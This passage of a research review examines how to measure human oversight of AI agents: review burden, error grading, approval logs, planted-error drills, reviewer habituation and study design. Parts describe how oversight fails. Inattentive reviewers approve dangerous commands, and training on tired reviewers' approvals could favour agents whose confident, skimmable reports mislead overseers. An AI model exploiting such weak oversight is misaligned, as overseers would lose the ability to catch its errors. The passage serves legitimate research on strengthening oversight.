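The share of cases reviewed is a crude measure of burden because a quick approval counts as much as an hour of repairs. Zavattari and colleagues count watching and intervening separately:

B = (W + 2I) / N

B is the burden, N is the number of tasks, W is the number of tasks the overseer watches, and I is the number of watched tasks in which the overseer intervenes. The Intervention Reduction Rate is the fall in B after a change to the agent, divided by the original B.

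The tests used small models that often asked needless questions. For example, if a user asked for the draft addressed to Sam, the agent might ask which draft the user meant, even though there was only one. The overseer was a program that had the right answer. It monitored only some of the tasks, and fewer as its simulated trust in the agent grew.

In one test of 200 tasks with the model Phi-4, the overseer watched 61 tasks and intervened in 10, for a burden of 0.405. After the researchers retrained part of the model, the burden was 0.290, which corresponds to 48 tasks watched and 5 interventions. The Intervention Reduction Rate was 28%. But failures across all 200 tasks, including those nobody watched, fell 64%, from 28 to 10.

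The two figures differ because most of the burden came from watching the agent, and the overseer's trust grew slowly. The formula also doesn't count failures that nobody watches, so an overseer who became too trusting and stopped watching would report a lower burden even if the agent made just as many mistakes. The paper therefore also reports all failures, watched or not.

The choice of tasks to watch added a lot of noise. In one test with another model, Qwen2.5-3B, the estimated reduction ranged from 45% to 95% depending only on the random numbers used to simulate the overseer. The weight of 2 is also an assumption, because nobody timed people doing the work.

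The two annotators, one of them the paper's first author, mostly agreed with the program about when to intervene. In a sample of 60 tasks, the other annotator's judgments implied an 81% fall in interventions, compared with 87% for the program. This supports the program's judgments but doesn't show how much effort human overseers would save.

The formula also gives all interventions equal weight. A needless question wastes a few seconds, whereas an agent that guesses what an ambiguous request means might send the wrong document. In three tests with Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to suppress needless questions, and the burden fell by 73% to 91%. But the number of ambiguous requests on which the agent acted without asking rose from 8 to 11, from 6 to 8 and from 5 to 9.

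## Checking whether oversight works once a system is in use

A company that sets its review policy before launch has to guess how well its reviewers will do. Once the system is in use, the company can check that guess against what the reviewers notice, approve and change.

### Grading errors by what users could notice

Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant*, describe how Adobe grades the mistakes of an AI assistant for marketers. The assistant, generally available since June 2024, answers questions about Adobe's software from its public documentation and looks up customers' own data. Separate teams build its components. Each grade depends on what the user can do about the error:

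| Grade | Definition |
|---|---|
| Severity 0 | The answer looks right but is wrong |
| Severity 1 | The answer looks wrong, and rephrasing the question does not help |
| Severity 2 | The answer looks wrong, but the user can get a right one by rephrasing |

The wrong hospital and its nearby chargers would be a severity 0 error. An error message that keeps coming back would be severity 1.

Whether an answer "looks wrong" is partly a matter of opinion and depends on whether the imagined user is an expert or a beginner. Adobe therefore asks its annotators a series of narrower questions. A decision tree combines their responses with what the assistant did at each stage to produce the grade, and an expert settles disagreements.

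Adobe can no longer annotate every conversation, so it picks a sample whose questions and answers resemble the full set. In a test, 400 conversations chosen this way gave as accurate an estimate of the share of conversations receiving each grade as 555 chosen at random. Adobe's specialists also try to provoke errors with difficult questions and compete on a leaderboard.

The teams concentrate on severity 0 errors and aim to get them below 5%. This goal can justify repairs that a team judged on accuracy would have no reason to make. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and 60 of those look right. If showing the sources let users notice 30 of the 60, accuracy would stay at 90%, but severity 0 errors would fall from 6% of answers to 3%. Maharaj and colleagues report that in their earlier work, better explanations and interface changes brought improvements comparable to those from upgrading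 the models. They do not publish the error rates, so outsiders can't judge the size of either gain.

The weakness in Adobe's grading is that annotators decide which errors a user could notice, and nobody tests whether users do notice them. People checking web agents often had the evidence linked on their screen and still approved wrong answers. Adobe could show a sample of graded answers to real users and measure what share of the errors they catch. If users accepted many of the severity 2 errors, which are supposed to look wrong, the grades would be too optimistic. The grades also leave out right answers that look wrong, which matter because users who reject them lose good work.

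### Mandatory checkpoints and reported trust

Some systems make checking mandatory. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) presents CoSLR, which uses several agents built on GPT-4o to help researchers review the published literature on a topic. At its three checkpoints, the user must approve the search strategy before CoSLR looks for papers, choose and upload the papers before it analyses them, and approve the final report before exporting it.

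Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried CoSLR for about 15 minutes in late 2025 and then filled in a questionnaire. In one question, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the generated summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two people (35%) chose 4 or 5, another 22 chose 3, and 19 chose 1 or 2.

The question measured trust, and the study did not observe whether anyone checked anything, so the result does not show that a third of users skipped the checks. The wording is also ambiguous, because someone who had checked carefully at all three checkpoints could reasonably see no need for *additional* checking. The study did not measure the quality of CoSLR's reports either, so there is no way to tell whether users trusted them too much. About 70% of participants said they would like more opportunities to intervene by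 hand, which does not suggest that most of them wanted less oversight.

Islam and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and their main conclusion does not depend on the 35%. A single confirmation completes each checkpoint, so a completed checkpoint proves only that someone confirmed. They suggest asking users to do more at the riskiest stages, such as opening a cited source or confirming particular claims against it. CoSLR already stores users' questions and the passages it retrieves. If it also recorded which passages users opened before approving a report, a later study could compare what users said with what they did.

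### Where developers do their checking

Interviews also rely on self-report, but they can show researchers which behaviour to look for. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

Much of the oversight happened before the agent started. Developers wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed a plan with it and split the work into small pieces. Most never followed the agent's reasoning while it worked. Small tasks finished quickly and were easy to test afterwards, so developers had little reason to watch. Intervening partway could also fail. One developer said that a redirected agent "doesn't get back on track", so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the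 request and start again. A developer whose log shows no interruptions could therefore still be overseeing the agent quite closely at other times.

Developers reviewed the finished code more or less carefully depending on what it was for. One who worked on part of a larger system said, "I read every single line", while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. A company-wide average review time would mix these cases, so it wouldn't show how long developers spend reviewing either kind of code.

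The developers also took shortcuts. Several treated a good plan as a sign that the agent had done good work, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The experiments on editing plans and on silent defects show how each shortcut can fail. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure how many errors these shortcuts let through, and a shortcut that misses few serious errors may be a sensible use of limited time.

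Observing people at work can reveal checks they forget to mention in an interview, but people may check more carefully when a researcher is watching. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues observed 19 developers using an agent on 33 unresolved software issues. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory.

### What usage logs can and cannot show

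Logs cover far more people than interviews can and don't depend on anyone's memory, but each kind of entry has more than one possible explanation.

| Log entry | What it measures | Why it is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | How often people let the work go ahead | The work may be good, or nobody may have looked |
| Interruptions | How often people stop the agent partway | People may have seen an error, changed their minds or got tired of waiting |
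| Edits | What people changed | An edit may fix an error, add one or reflect taste |
| Time before approval | The most time a person can have spent reading | The person may have been doing something else |
| Rate of disagreement over time | Whether people object less often than before | The agent may have improved |

Review time is most informative when it is very short. Someone who approves 500 lines of code in two seconds has not read them, but taking ten minutes doesn't prove that they did, since they may have been doing something else.

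Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed logs from Claude Code, a coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with about 5% for new users.

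Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble and step in when they need to. This is plausible, but there are other explanations:

- Someone who approves each action can simply refuse at the prompt. Once they turn the prompts off, they have to interrupt, even if they pay no more attention than before.
- Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks that need more guidance.
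- The two averages cover all users, so the people who turned off approvals may not be the people who interrupted.

Many interruptions also had nothing to do with catching errors. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In about a third, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

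### Two explanations for a 97% approval rate

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. The company took this as a sign that many people were clicking through by reflex. But most requests are for safe, routine commands, and a careful person would approve those too. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous:

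| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 90 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Safe requests refused | 210 of 9,900 | 297 of 9,900 |
| All requests approved | 97% | 97% |

The approval rate is the same, although one reviewer stops 90 dangerous commands and the other stops three.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, but that rate doesn't show how carefully they read the permission requests. Plans invite suggestions, so a user may reject a sound one to add a detail or choose a different approach.

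Changes over time are a little more informative. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents submitted to public software projects in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on individual lines fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

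Yu and colleagues consider whether reviewers had learned to trust the agents for good reason, were overloaded, or had fallen into a habit of approving. They favour habit, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. This is weak evidence, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on and an approval needs fewer comments than a request for changes. All four main agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. The median delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes the time a change spent waiting in a queue, so it is a poor measure of how long reviewers spent reading.

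The wording of the comments doesn't settle the question either. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for signs of habituation in the language of reviews from the same collection, but the median comment was only 11 words long, and reviewers differed widely in what they commented on.

To find out whether approvals are justified, a company has to check some of the approved work. It can take a random sample and have someone who did not see the first verdict review it thoroughly. The audit should include the trace, which can reveal failures that a record of users' clicks would not. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs by a hand-built team of agents. In 26 of them, a content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

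### Planted errors and reliance drills

If serious errors are rare, an audit of a few hundred approvals may not find any. A company can get around this by planting errors, as researchers do in laboratory tasks.

Anthropic ran such a test in a study environment with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers knew Anthropic was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

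Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The sample is large enough that chance has little effect on the overall rate. Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused safe requests. If they refused 3% of them, as ordinary users do, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8, which is low.

This is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate. It may still exaggerate the problem in ordinary use, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Fatigue may not fully explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the people who got through 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to support replacing manual approval with an automated check by default.

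Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose running such tests regularly at work. They compare these reliance drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. An organisation would:

1. decide what kind of error to plant, making it serious enough to matter but not too obvious
2. assess what could go wrong if someone acted on it
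3. run the drill without announcing the exact time
4. look for any harm and correct it
5. warn or train people who missed the error, or change the system if many did

In the paper's example, an AI drafts doctors' replies to patients. In about one email in a thousand, it would deliberately include a small but important medical mistake. The software would stop the doctor from sending that email, and doctors could suspend these drills when a message was urgent. The paper shows that such errors are easy to generate. When told to mislead the user, GPT-4o mini confidently attributed a heart sound to the wrong condition, though it usually gave the right answer without that instruction.

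A cautious rate of one email in a thousand produces little data. A doctor who sends 50 emails a day would face about 12 drills in a working year. If the doctor caught nine, the estimated catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 95%. The proposal would flag a doctor as possibly over-reliant after a single miss, yet even a doctor who catches 90% of such errors has a 72% chance of missing at least one of the 12. Drills are therefore much better for measuring a whole department than for judging individuals.

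Hunter and colleagues count a miss as over-reliance only if the person would have done better alone, and a drill by itself does not show that. The organisation would also need to track false alarms, because a doctor could pass every drill by rewriting every draft.

More realistic drills are riskier. An unannounced drill in the real system shows how people normally behave, but someone may act on the false information before anyone can stop it. For nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment. Frequent drills could also make staff anxious, teach them to distrust good advice or push them towards AI tools that their employer does not monitor. Hunter and colleagues recommend explaining each drill afterwards to the person tested.

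It is unknown whether drills reduce over-reliance. Hunter and colleagues outlined a trial in which about 150 medical students would work without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills followed by feedback, but did not run it. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed more silent defects after seeing their earlier results, but that study could not separate the effect of feedback from the effect of practice.

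### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

Drills and logs rely on an attentive person still knowing how to spot the error. In their August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that this ability fades, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer".

Oversight may weaken during use because an agent produces plans, actions and requests faster than a person can examine them, so people approve quickly and rely on shortcuts. Because the agent does the task, people also get less practice at it and can gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge its work. They may then be least prepared for the rare, difficult cases where the agent most needs correcting. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

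Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make careless review worse. Developers often train models on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that write such reports, which make the next reviewer even less careful.

Very little of this has been measured on agents. Most of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from people using chatbots, including an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. For agents, the paper relies largely on developers' own accounts, including the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Passi is an author of both papers. One of those developers said of agent-written code that "my understanding of it is very surface level". That makes the code harder to review, but unfamiliarity with one program doesn't show that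 the developer has become worse at reading code in general.

Anthropic used a planted command to measure attention within a session, and that attention might recover after a break. Yu and colleagues recorded changes in reviewers' habits over several months but could not tell whether those changes were mistakes. Neither study tested whether people had lost a skill. Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential training loop but offer no measurements of it in an agent that people use.

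They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions and asks the person to authorise them. This is a good reason to expect overseeing an agent to be harder, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it over time, and practice might improve some of the skills involved.

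A direct test of whether people lose skill while overseeing agents would measure how well they find deliberately planted errors without AI help, before and after several months of oversight. A similar group would keep doing the work themselves, so that researchers could separate lost skill from other changes.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers have people regularly do the task without AI, rotate reviewers and give them breaks. They also suggest monitoring review times, rates of disagreement and responses to planted errors, but warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge staff. Reviewers who know their employer is timing them can also leave the window open longer without reading more.

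## Why studies of inspection and correction tools are hard to run and interpret

Finding out whether overseers lose skill would take months, but even a one-hour test of a new display is hard to interpret. The existing studies also differ in almost every respect:

| Study | System and year | People and task | Errors | Compared with | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nushi and colleagues | Image-captioning pipeline, 2018 | Crowd workers judged captions for 1,000 images | Natural | Predicting "satisfactory" every time | How well rules predicted bad captions |
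| Sung and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2025 | Crowd workers labelled agents' steps in maths problems | Natural | Other scoring formulas | Match between the verifier and people's labels |
| Epperson and colleagues | Magentic-One, 2025 | 14 people from Microsoft diagnosed or steered failed runs | Natural, from two chosen runs | A reduced tool, for diagnosis only | Errors described, runs put right |
| *Plan-Then-Execute* | GPT-3.5-turbo, 2025 | 248 crowd workers edited plans or controlled steps | Natural, with half the plans faulty | The agent working alone | Calibrated trust, correct results |
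| Maharaj and colleagues | Adobe's assistant, 2025 | Annotators graded customers' conversations | Natural | No comparison group | Share of wrong answers that look right |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | GPT-5, 2026 | 12 technology employees judged web agents' answers | Natural, with half the answers wrong | The existing trace | Accuracy, time, confidence |
| Islam and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2026 | 63 people tried a literature-review tool | Natural, not measured | No comparison group | Questionnaire ratings |
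| Chatrath and colleagues | 16 agent systems, 2026 | Agents audited hospital records, with no human reviewers | Natural | Other review policies | Share of cases needing review |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | Model not named, 2026 | 36 people completed Python tasks | Seeded | The same people's work on correct code and visible failures | Silent defects fixed |
| Shi and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 2026 | 416 crowd workers answered questions from eight datasets | Natural, on tasks chosen for difficulty | People working alone | Accuracy where the model was right or wrong |

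Readers cannot use these results to rank the tools. People caught 54% of the web agent's wrong answers and fixed 39% of the coding agent's silent defects, but the two figures involve different people, errors and definitions of success.

### How many judgments a small improvement requires

In the third web-agent study, accuracy was 72.9% with the old display and 77.1% with the new one, or 35 and 37 correct judgments out of 48. To find out how large a study would have to be to detect a real rise of this size, researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it exists. They also usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of judgments needed for each display is then

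n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates, and 1.96 and 0.842 are the positions on a standard normal curve that correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. With 35/48 and 37/48, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.1975 + 0.1766) / 0.0417² ≈ 1,690

The study had 48 judgments per display, about one thirty-fifth of that number. Even if all 48 had been independent, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the new display had raised accuracy to about 93%.

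Judgments by the same person are not independent, because a careful person tends to do well on all of them. If each person uses only one display, researchers have to multiply the required number by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With eight judgments each and a modest correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.7. The study would then need about 2,870 judgments per display, from about 360 people. Having everyone use both displays, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did, cancels out general differences in skill and so reduces the number. It does not cancel out differences in how much the new display helps each person.

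A larger study needs more tasks as well as more people. Having a thousand people judge the same eight answers can establish which display works better for those eight, but it provides little evidence about other answers.

A team that can recruit only 12 people can still learn why participants miss errors, and could detect a very large improvement. To measure a small one, it would have to pool data with other teams. Researchers should decide in advance the smallest improvement worth having, and report a confidence interval instead of treating a non-significant result as proof of no benefit.

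A study of catch rates needs even more data, because only the wrong outputs count. Detecting a rise in the catch rate from 54% to 64% takes about 375 wrong outputs per display. That requires about 750 judgments per display if half of all outputs are wrong, and nearly 19,000 if only 2% are wrong, as might happen with a good agent.

### Planted errors and rare errors

When researchers plant errors, they know exactly what people should find, but they also decide how hard the errors are to find, and that difficulty had a large effect on the results of *Looks Fine to Me*. Natural errors are more realistic, but researchers still choose which ones to use, as Shi and colleagues did when they picked eight datasets from more than forty candidates. To make results comparable, researchers could measure how often a separate group finds each error without aid, then report results for each error.

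The share of wrong outputs also affects how people behave. Someone who expects half the answers to be wrong has good reason to reject an answer on a slight suspicion. If only one answer in 50 is wrong, the same suspicion is usually a false alarm.

Signal detection theory shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that Reviewer B from the opening example, whose sensitivity (d′) was 1.56, considers a missed error exactly as bad as a false alarm and wants to get as many verdicts right as possible. B's best criterion is then

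c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the share of outputs that are wrong.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | B's catch rate at the best criterion |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78% |
| 20% | 46% |
| 2% | 4% |

B is equally good at telling right from wrong in all three cases. If B considered a missed error 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the catch rate at 2% would be 58%. Real reviewers don't do this calculation, but they may drift in the same direction as they learn how rarely the system fails. They may also stop paying attention, which would lower their sensitivity. If a study reports only the catch rate, readers can't tell these two causes apart, and they call for different remedies.

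Researchers can get closer to ordinary use by starting with a run of correct outputs. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. But hospital staff would see far more than 10 correct suggestions before a wrong one, and an error rate of 30% is much higher than a hospital would tolerate. A stronger design would randomly assign people to different error rates without telling them which they had.

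### Physicians using an AI that gets worse

An AI's reliability can also change while people are using it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were physicians in training and 11 were experienced physicians.

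Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but set its recommendations to be right nine times in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and never in the fourth. In the fourth block, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the recommendation first. The others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer.

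Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where every recommendation was wrong and participants followed it 42% of the time. In that block, participants who answered before seeing the recommendation were right 52% of the time after seeing it, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and 18 did so when the researchers asked whether the system had changed.

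Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, at least for the group that answered first, because their initial answers did not become significantly less accurate, but they were abandoning correct ones. Their confidence in their initial answers also fell, which suggests some of them doubted themselves instead of the AI.

The last block is harder to interpret because the researchers introduced mismatched pictures and bad recommendations at the same time, and participants may have been reacting to both. No group had an AI that stayed reliable, and the first block contained only one AI error, too few to measure how well any individual caught errors while the system was working well. A follow-up could give some people an AI that stays reliable and vary when the failure begins for the others. It could also make the decline slower or less complete, since few real systems drop from 90% to 0% accuracy within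 40 cases.

A conventional study that fixed reliability at 90% would have covered only the first block and missed the later decline. Even in that block, participants did worse than the AI alone.

### Proxy tasks and ratings

A proxy task is a simplified substitute for the work a system is meant to support. For example, to see whether people understand an AI's explanations, researchers may ask them to predict what the AI will decide. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from proxy tasks carry over to real decisions.

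Both online experiments used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal's share of fat exceeded a certain level. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with both kinds of explanation, one after the other.

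| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Mean trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| People who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Judging the meal** | | |
| Mean trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| People who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

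Preferences reversed between the two tasks, and in the real task people preferred and trusted the explanation that left them worse at correcting the AI. A company that chose its design by asking those users would have picked the ingredient lists and made its users 15 percentage points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The ratings from the proxy task happened to favour the better design, but the performance scores from that task showed no difference.

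The two experiments used different people and the differences in trust were small, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They believe the proxy task forced people to study the explanations, while people making a real decision could ignore them.

Asking people to think aloud may have a similar effect. When 11 other people did the real task while describing their thoughts, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. This may have made them look harder at the explanations. Most were also graduate students rather than online workers, so thinking aloud may not be the only reason for the difference.

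Studies of agents have this problem too. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues encouraged people to think aloud while they tried the three shorter displays, and the recorded times include the talking. Any experiment that asks people whether an answer is correct also makes them check something they might otherwise have accepted. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, 12 regular users of AI described checking less when they were rushed or the task was unimportant. One would give an agent a task, do something else and come back to look only at the result.

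A more realistic study would give people a job to finish, let them decide whether to check the agent's work, and pay them for a correct final result. Researchers could ask a separate group to think aloud.

### When the right answer is disputed

A catch rate also depends on who decides what counts as an error. In the first web-agent study, only one of the ten lists of tuna recipes was fully correct. Of the other nine, the researchers counted five as wrong and three as reasonable but incomplete, and a participant had knowingly accepted the last one. The failure rate is 50% if only the five wrong lists count as failures, and 90% if every list that wasn't fully correct counts.

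Mistakes in an answer key distort results more as agents improve. Shi and colleagues required the answers in their datasets to be at least 90% accurate, which is reasonable for models that are wrong about a third of the time. But suppose an agent answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 50 wrong, and the key is wrong on a random 10% of questions. Then 140 of the agent's answers would differ from the key, of which 45 would be real errors and 95 would be correct. A perfect reviewer would reject only 45 of those 140, so their measured catch rate would be 32%.

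To reduce this problem, two experts could independently decide the right answer without seeing the agent's. Researchers should then report how often the experts agreed and give the results both with and without the disputed cases. Removing those cases altogether, as Sung and colleagues did with half of their largest set of labels, makes the remaining task easier than real work. Answers can also go out of date, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues checked their benchmark's answers and updated those that had changed. Saving copies of the web pages would let later teams use the same answers.

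### Test conditions that differ from ordinary use

The handmade displays in a Wizard-of-Oz study may be better than anything a program could produce. For example, if the agent had taken a screenshot before a page finished loading, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took a new one themselves. A real program would also make its own mistakes, such as highlighting the wrong sentence. The next step would be to build the program, measure how often it makes such mistakes, and repeat the study with its output.

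Participants who work for the company that built the tool may want a colleague's project to succeed. Some have also used the tool before. Eight of the 12 people who tried the three shorter displays already knew Magentic-UI from the first study, which could have made the original trace easier for them to use. Researchers could recruit from outside the company, avoid telling participants which version is new, and have another team repeat the study.

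People also change as they use a tool. They may pay extra attention to a new display for an hour and then stop noticing it, or find it confusing at first and useful after a week. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed far more silent defects in the second half of the session. Varying the order of the tools prevents practice from favouring one of them, but only repeated sessions over several weeks would show whether a tool's benefit lasts.

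Time limits can give participants too much time or too little. Someone with five minutes for each answer may check more than they would at work, where nobody has set aside time for it. A developer who gets only half an hour to repair an agent's run may have to stop before a good idea produces results. Researchers could let people choose how long to spend and pay them partly for speed and partly for accuracy. They should also measure how long the task takes by hand, because a tool that cuts checking time from six minutes to four is of little use if the whole task takes three by hand. In the study of the three shorter displays, participants only estimated the time by hand.

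Participants with a browser may do the task themselves, as many did in the third web-agent study. Recording which pages they open would show how often this happens. Adding a group that sees only the question and the final answer would show how well people do without the trace.

### Selection problems and changing models

Some people will not join a study that might take away their AI tools. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that this undermined its experiment on whether AI speeds up software developers. Developers submitted tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each one. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

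METR began a second round in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before. By then, more developers were refusing to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One explained, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours". Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

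Tasks now took returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks that would have benefited most were missing from the study. The time records were also unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy.

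The experiment measured speed instead of oversight, but a trial of an inspection tool could fail in the same way. Developers who rely heavily on agents might refuse to join a comparison group that has to read every line of code. The remaining volunteers might be people who enjoy careful checking, so the trial would overstate the share of errors that users catch.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, and fixed tasks that developers cannot withhold. It might also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This would stop developers from choosing tasks based on whether they might lose access to AI, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the study would need more people to detect the same effect. Studies of oversight could avoid part of the problem by letting everyone keep their agent and varying only the display or the review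 process.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, collected other remedies. They interviewed 16 experts who had run human uplift studies, which measure how much access to AI changes people's performance. Several of the remedies suit trials of oversight tools:

- People in a group without AI may secretly use it. Researchers can lend them restricted laptops, or offer an amnesty afterwards so that people admit it and the researchers can exclude their data.
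- Experience with AI varies widely. Researchers can measure it first, balance the groups by experience and give everyone basic training.
- Participants know which tool they are using and may try harder with the new one. Researchers can at least hide this from whoever marks the results.
- Companies often release new features to some users before others. If they choose the first group at random, they can compare it with those still waiting.

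A provider may also change a model during a study without telling the researchers. One expert described a model that began refusing requests it had accepted before, and the researchers no longer had access to the old version. The experts want providers to keep a fixed version available until a study ends. Researchers who test inspection can often avoid this problem by saving the agent's outputs and showing every participant the same ones. Correction is harder to test this way because the agent has to respond to what each participant changes.

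Saved outputs still go out of date. Schlicker and colleagues collected their data between October 2023 and May 2024 and published the results in November 2026. Their findings may have aged fairly well, because the team chose the AI's errors themselves and did not depend on a particular model. A study of the mistakes one agent makes naturally goes out of date faster. If researchers publish their materials, another team can repeat part of the study with a newer agent to see whether people still miss the same kinds of error.

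These remedies are mostly proposals. Paskov and colleagues did not test them, and only one of their experts worked at an AI company.

### Simulated users and crowdsourced tests

Because human studies are slow, developers may want to use a language model as a simulated user. It can try hundreds of displays overnight and point out missing information or confusing instructions, but it is much less suitable for measuring oversight. The language models in *Beyond Accuracy* caught nearly every error visible to them, whereas people often miss errors on their screen. According to Kulveit and colleagues, simulated users probably understate people's emotions, bias, fatigue and individual differences.

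Developers could check a simulation by having it repeat experiments with known results. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people who read an AI's explanation caught far fewer errors than people who had the full article. If simulated reviewers did equally well in both conditions, the simulation would have failed to reproduce the effect that designers most need to know about. Even a close match would not be conclusive, because the model might have been trained on the published study. Unpublished results would make a better test.

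Crowdsourcing also saves money, and it uses real people. *HINT* (Chen, Schnabel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a standard procedure for testing AI features before release. Participants first learn the task, then do it twice without AI and four times with it, answering a short questionnaire each time. The software records what they do and produces a report. Developers can repeat the test after changing the model.

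One study tested two features of an email program, one that ranked search results and one that marked messages containing events. It ran eight tests with 50 people each and analysed data from 313 of the 400. In some tests, the AI became better or worse halfway through. People using the search feature reacted to both improvements and declines. People using the event detector relied on it less when it got worse, but no more when it improved. One participant said, "It was wrong so often I just ignored it."

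The first sessions, without AI, revealed differences between groups. In one comparison, people assigned to the better AI were worse at the task even before they saw the AI. Without those sessions, the researchers could have blamed the AI for the difference. Repeated sessions also showed changes that a single trial would have missed.

The procedure is cheap. Participants earned at most $8 each, so a test with 50 people would cost at most $400, excluding the platform's fees. At that rate, the example above with 360 people per display would cost about $5,800, which most companies that build agents can easily afford.

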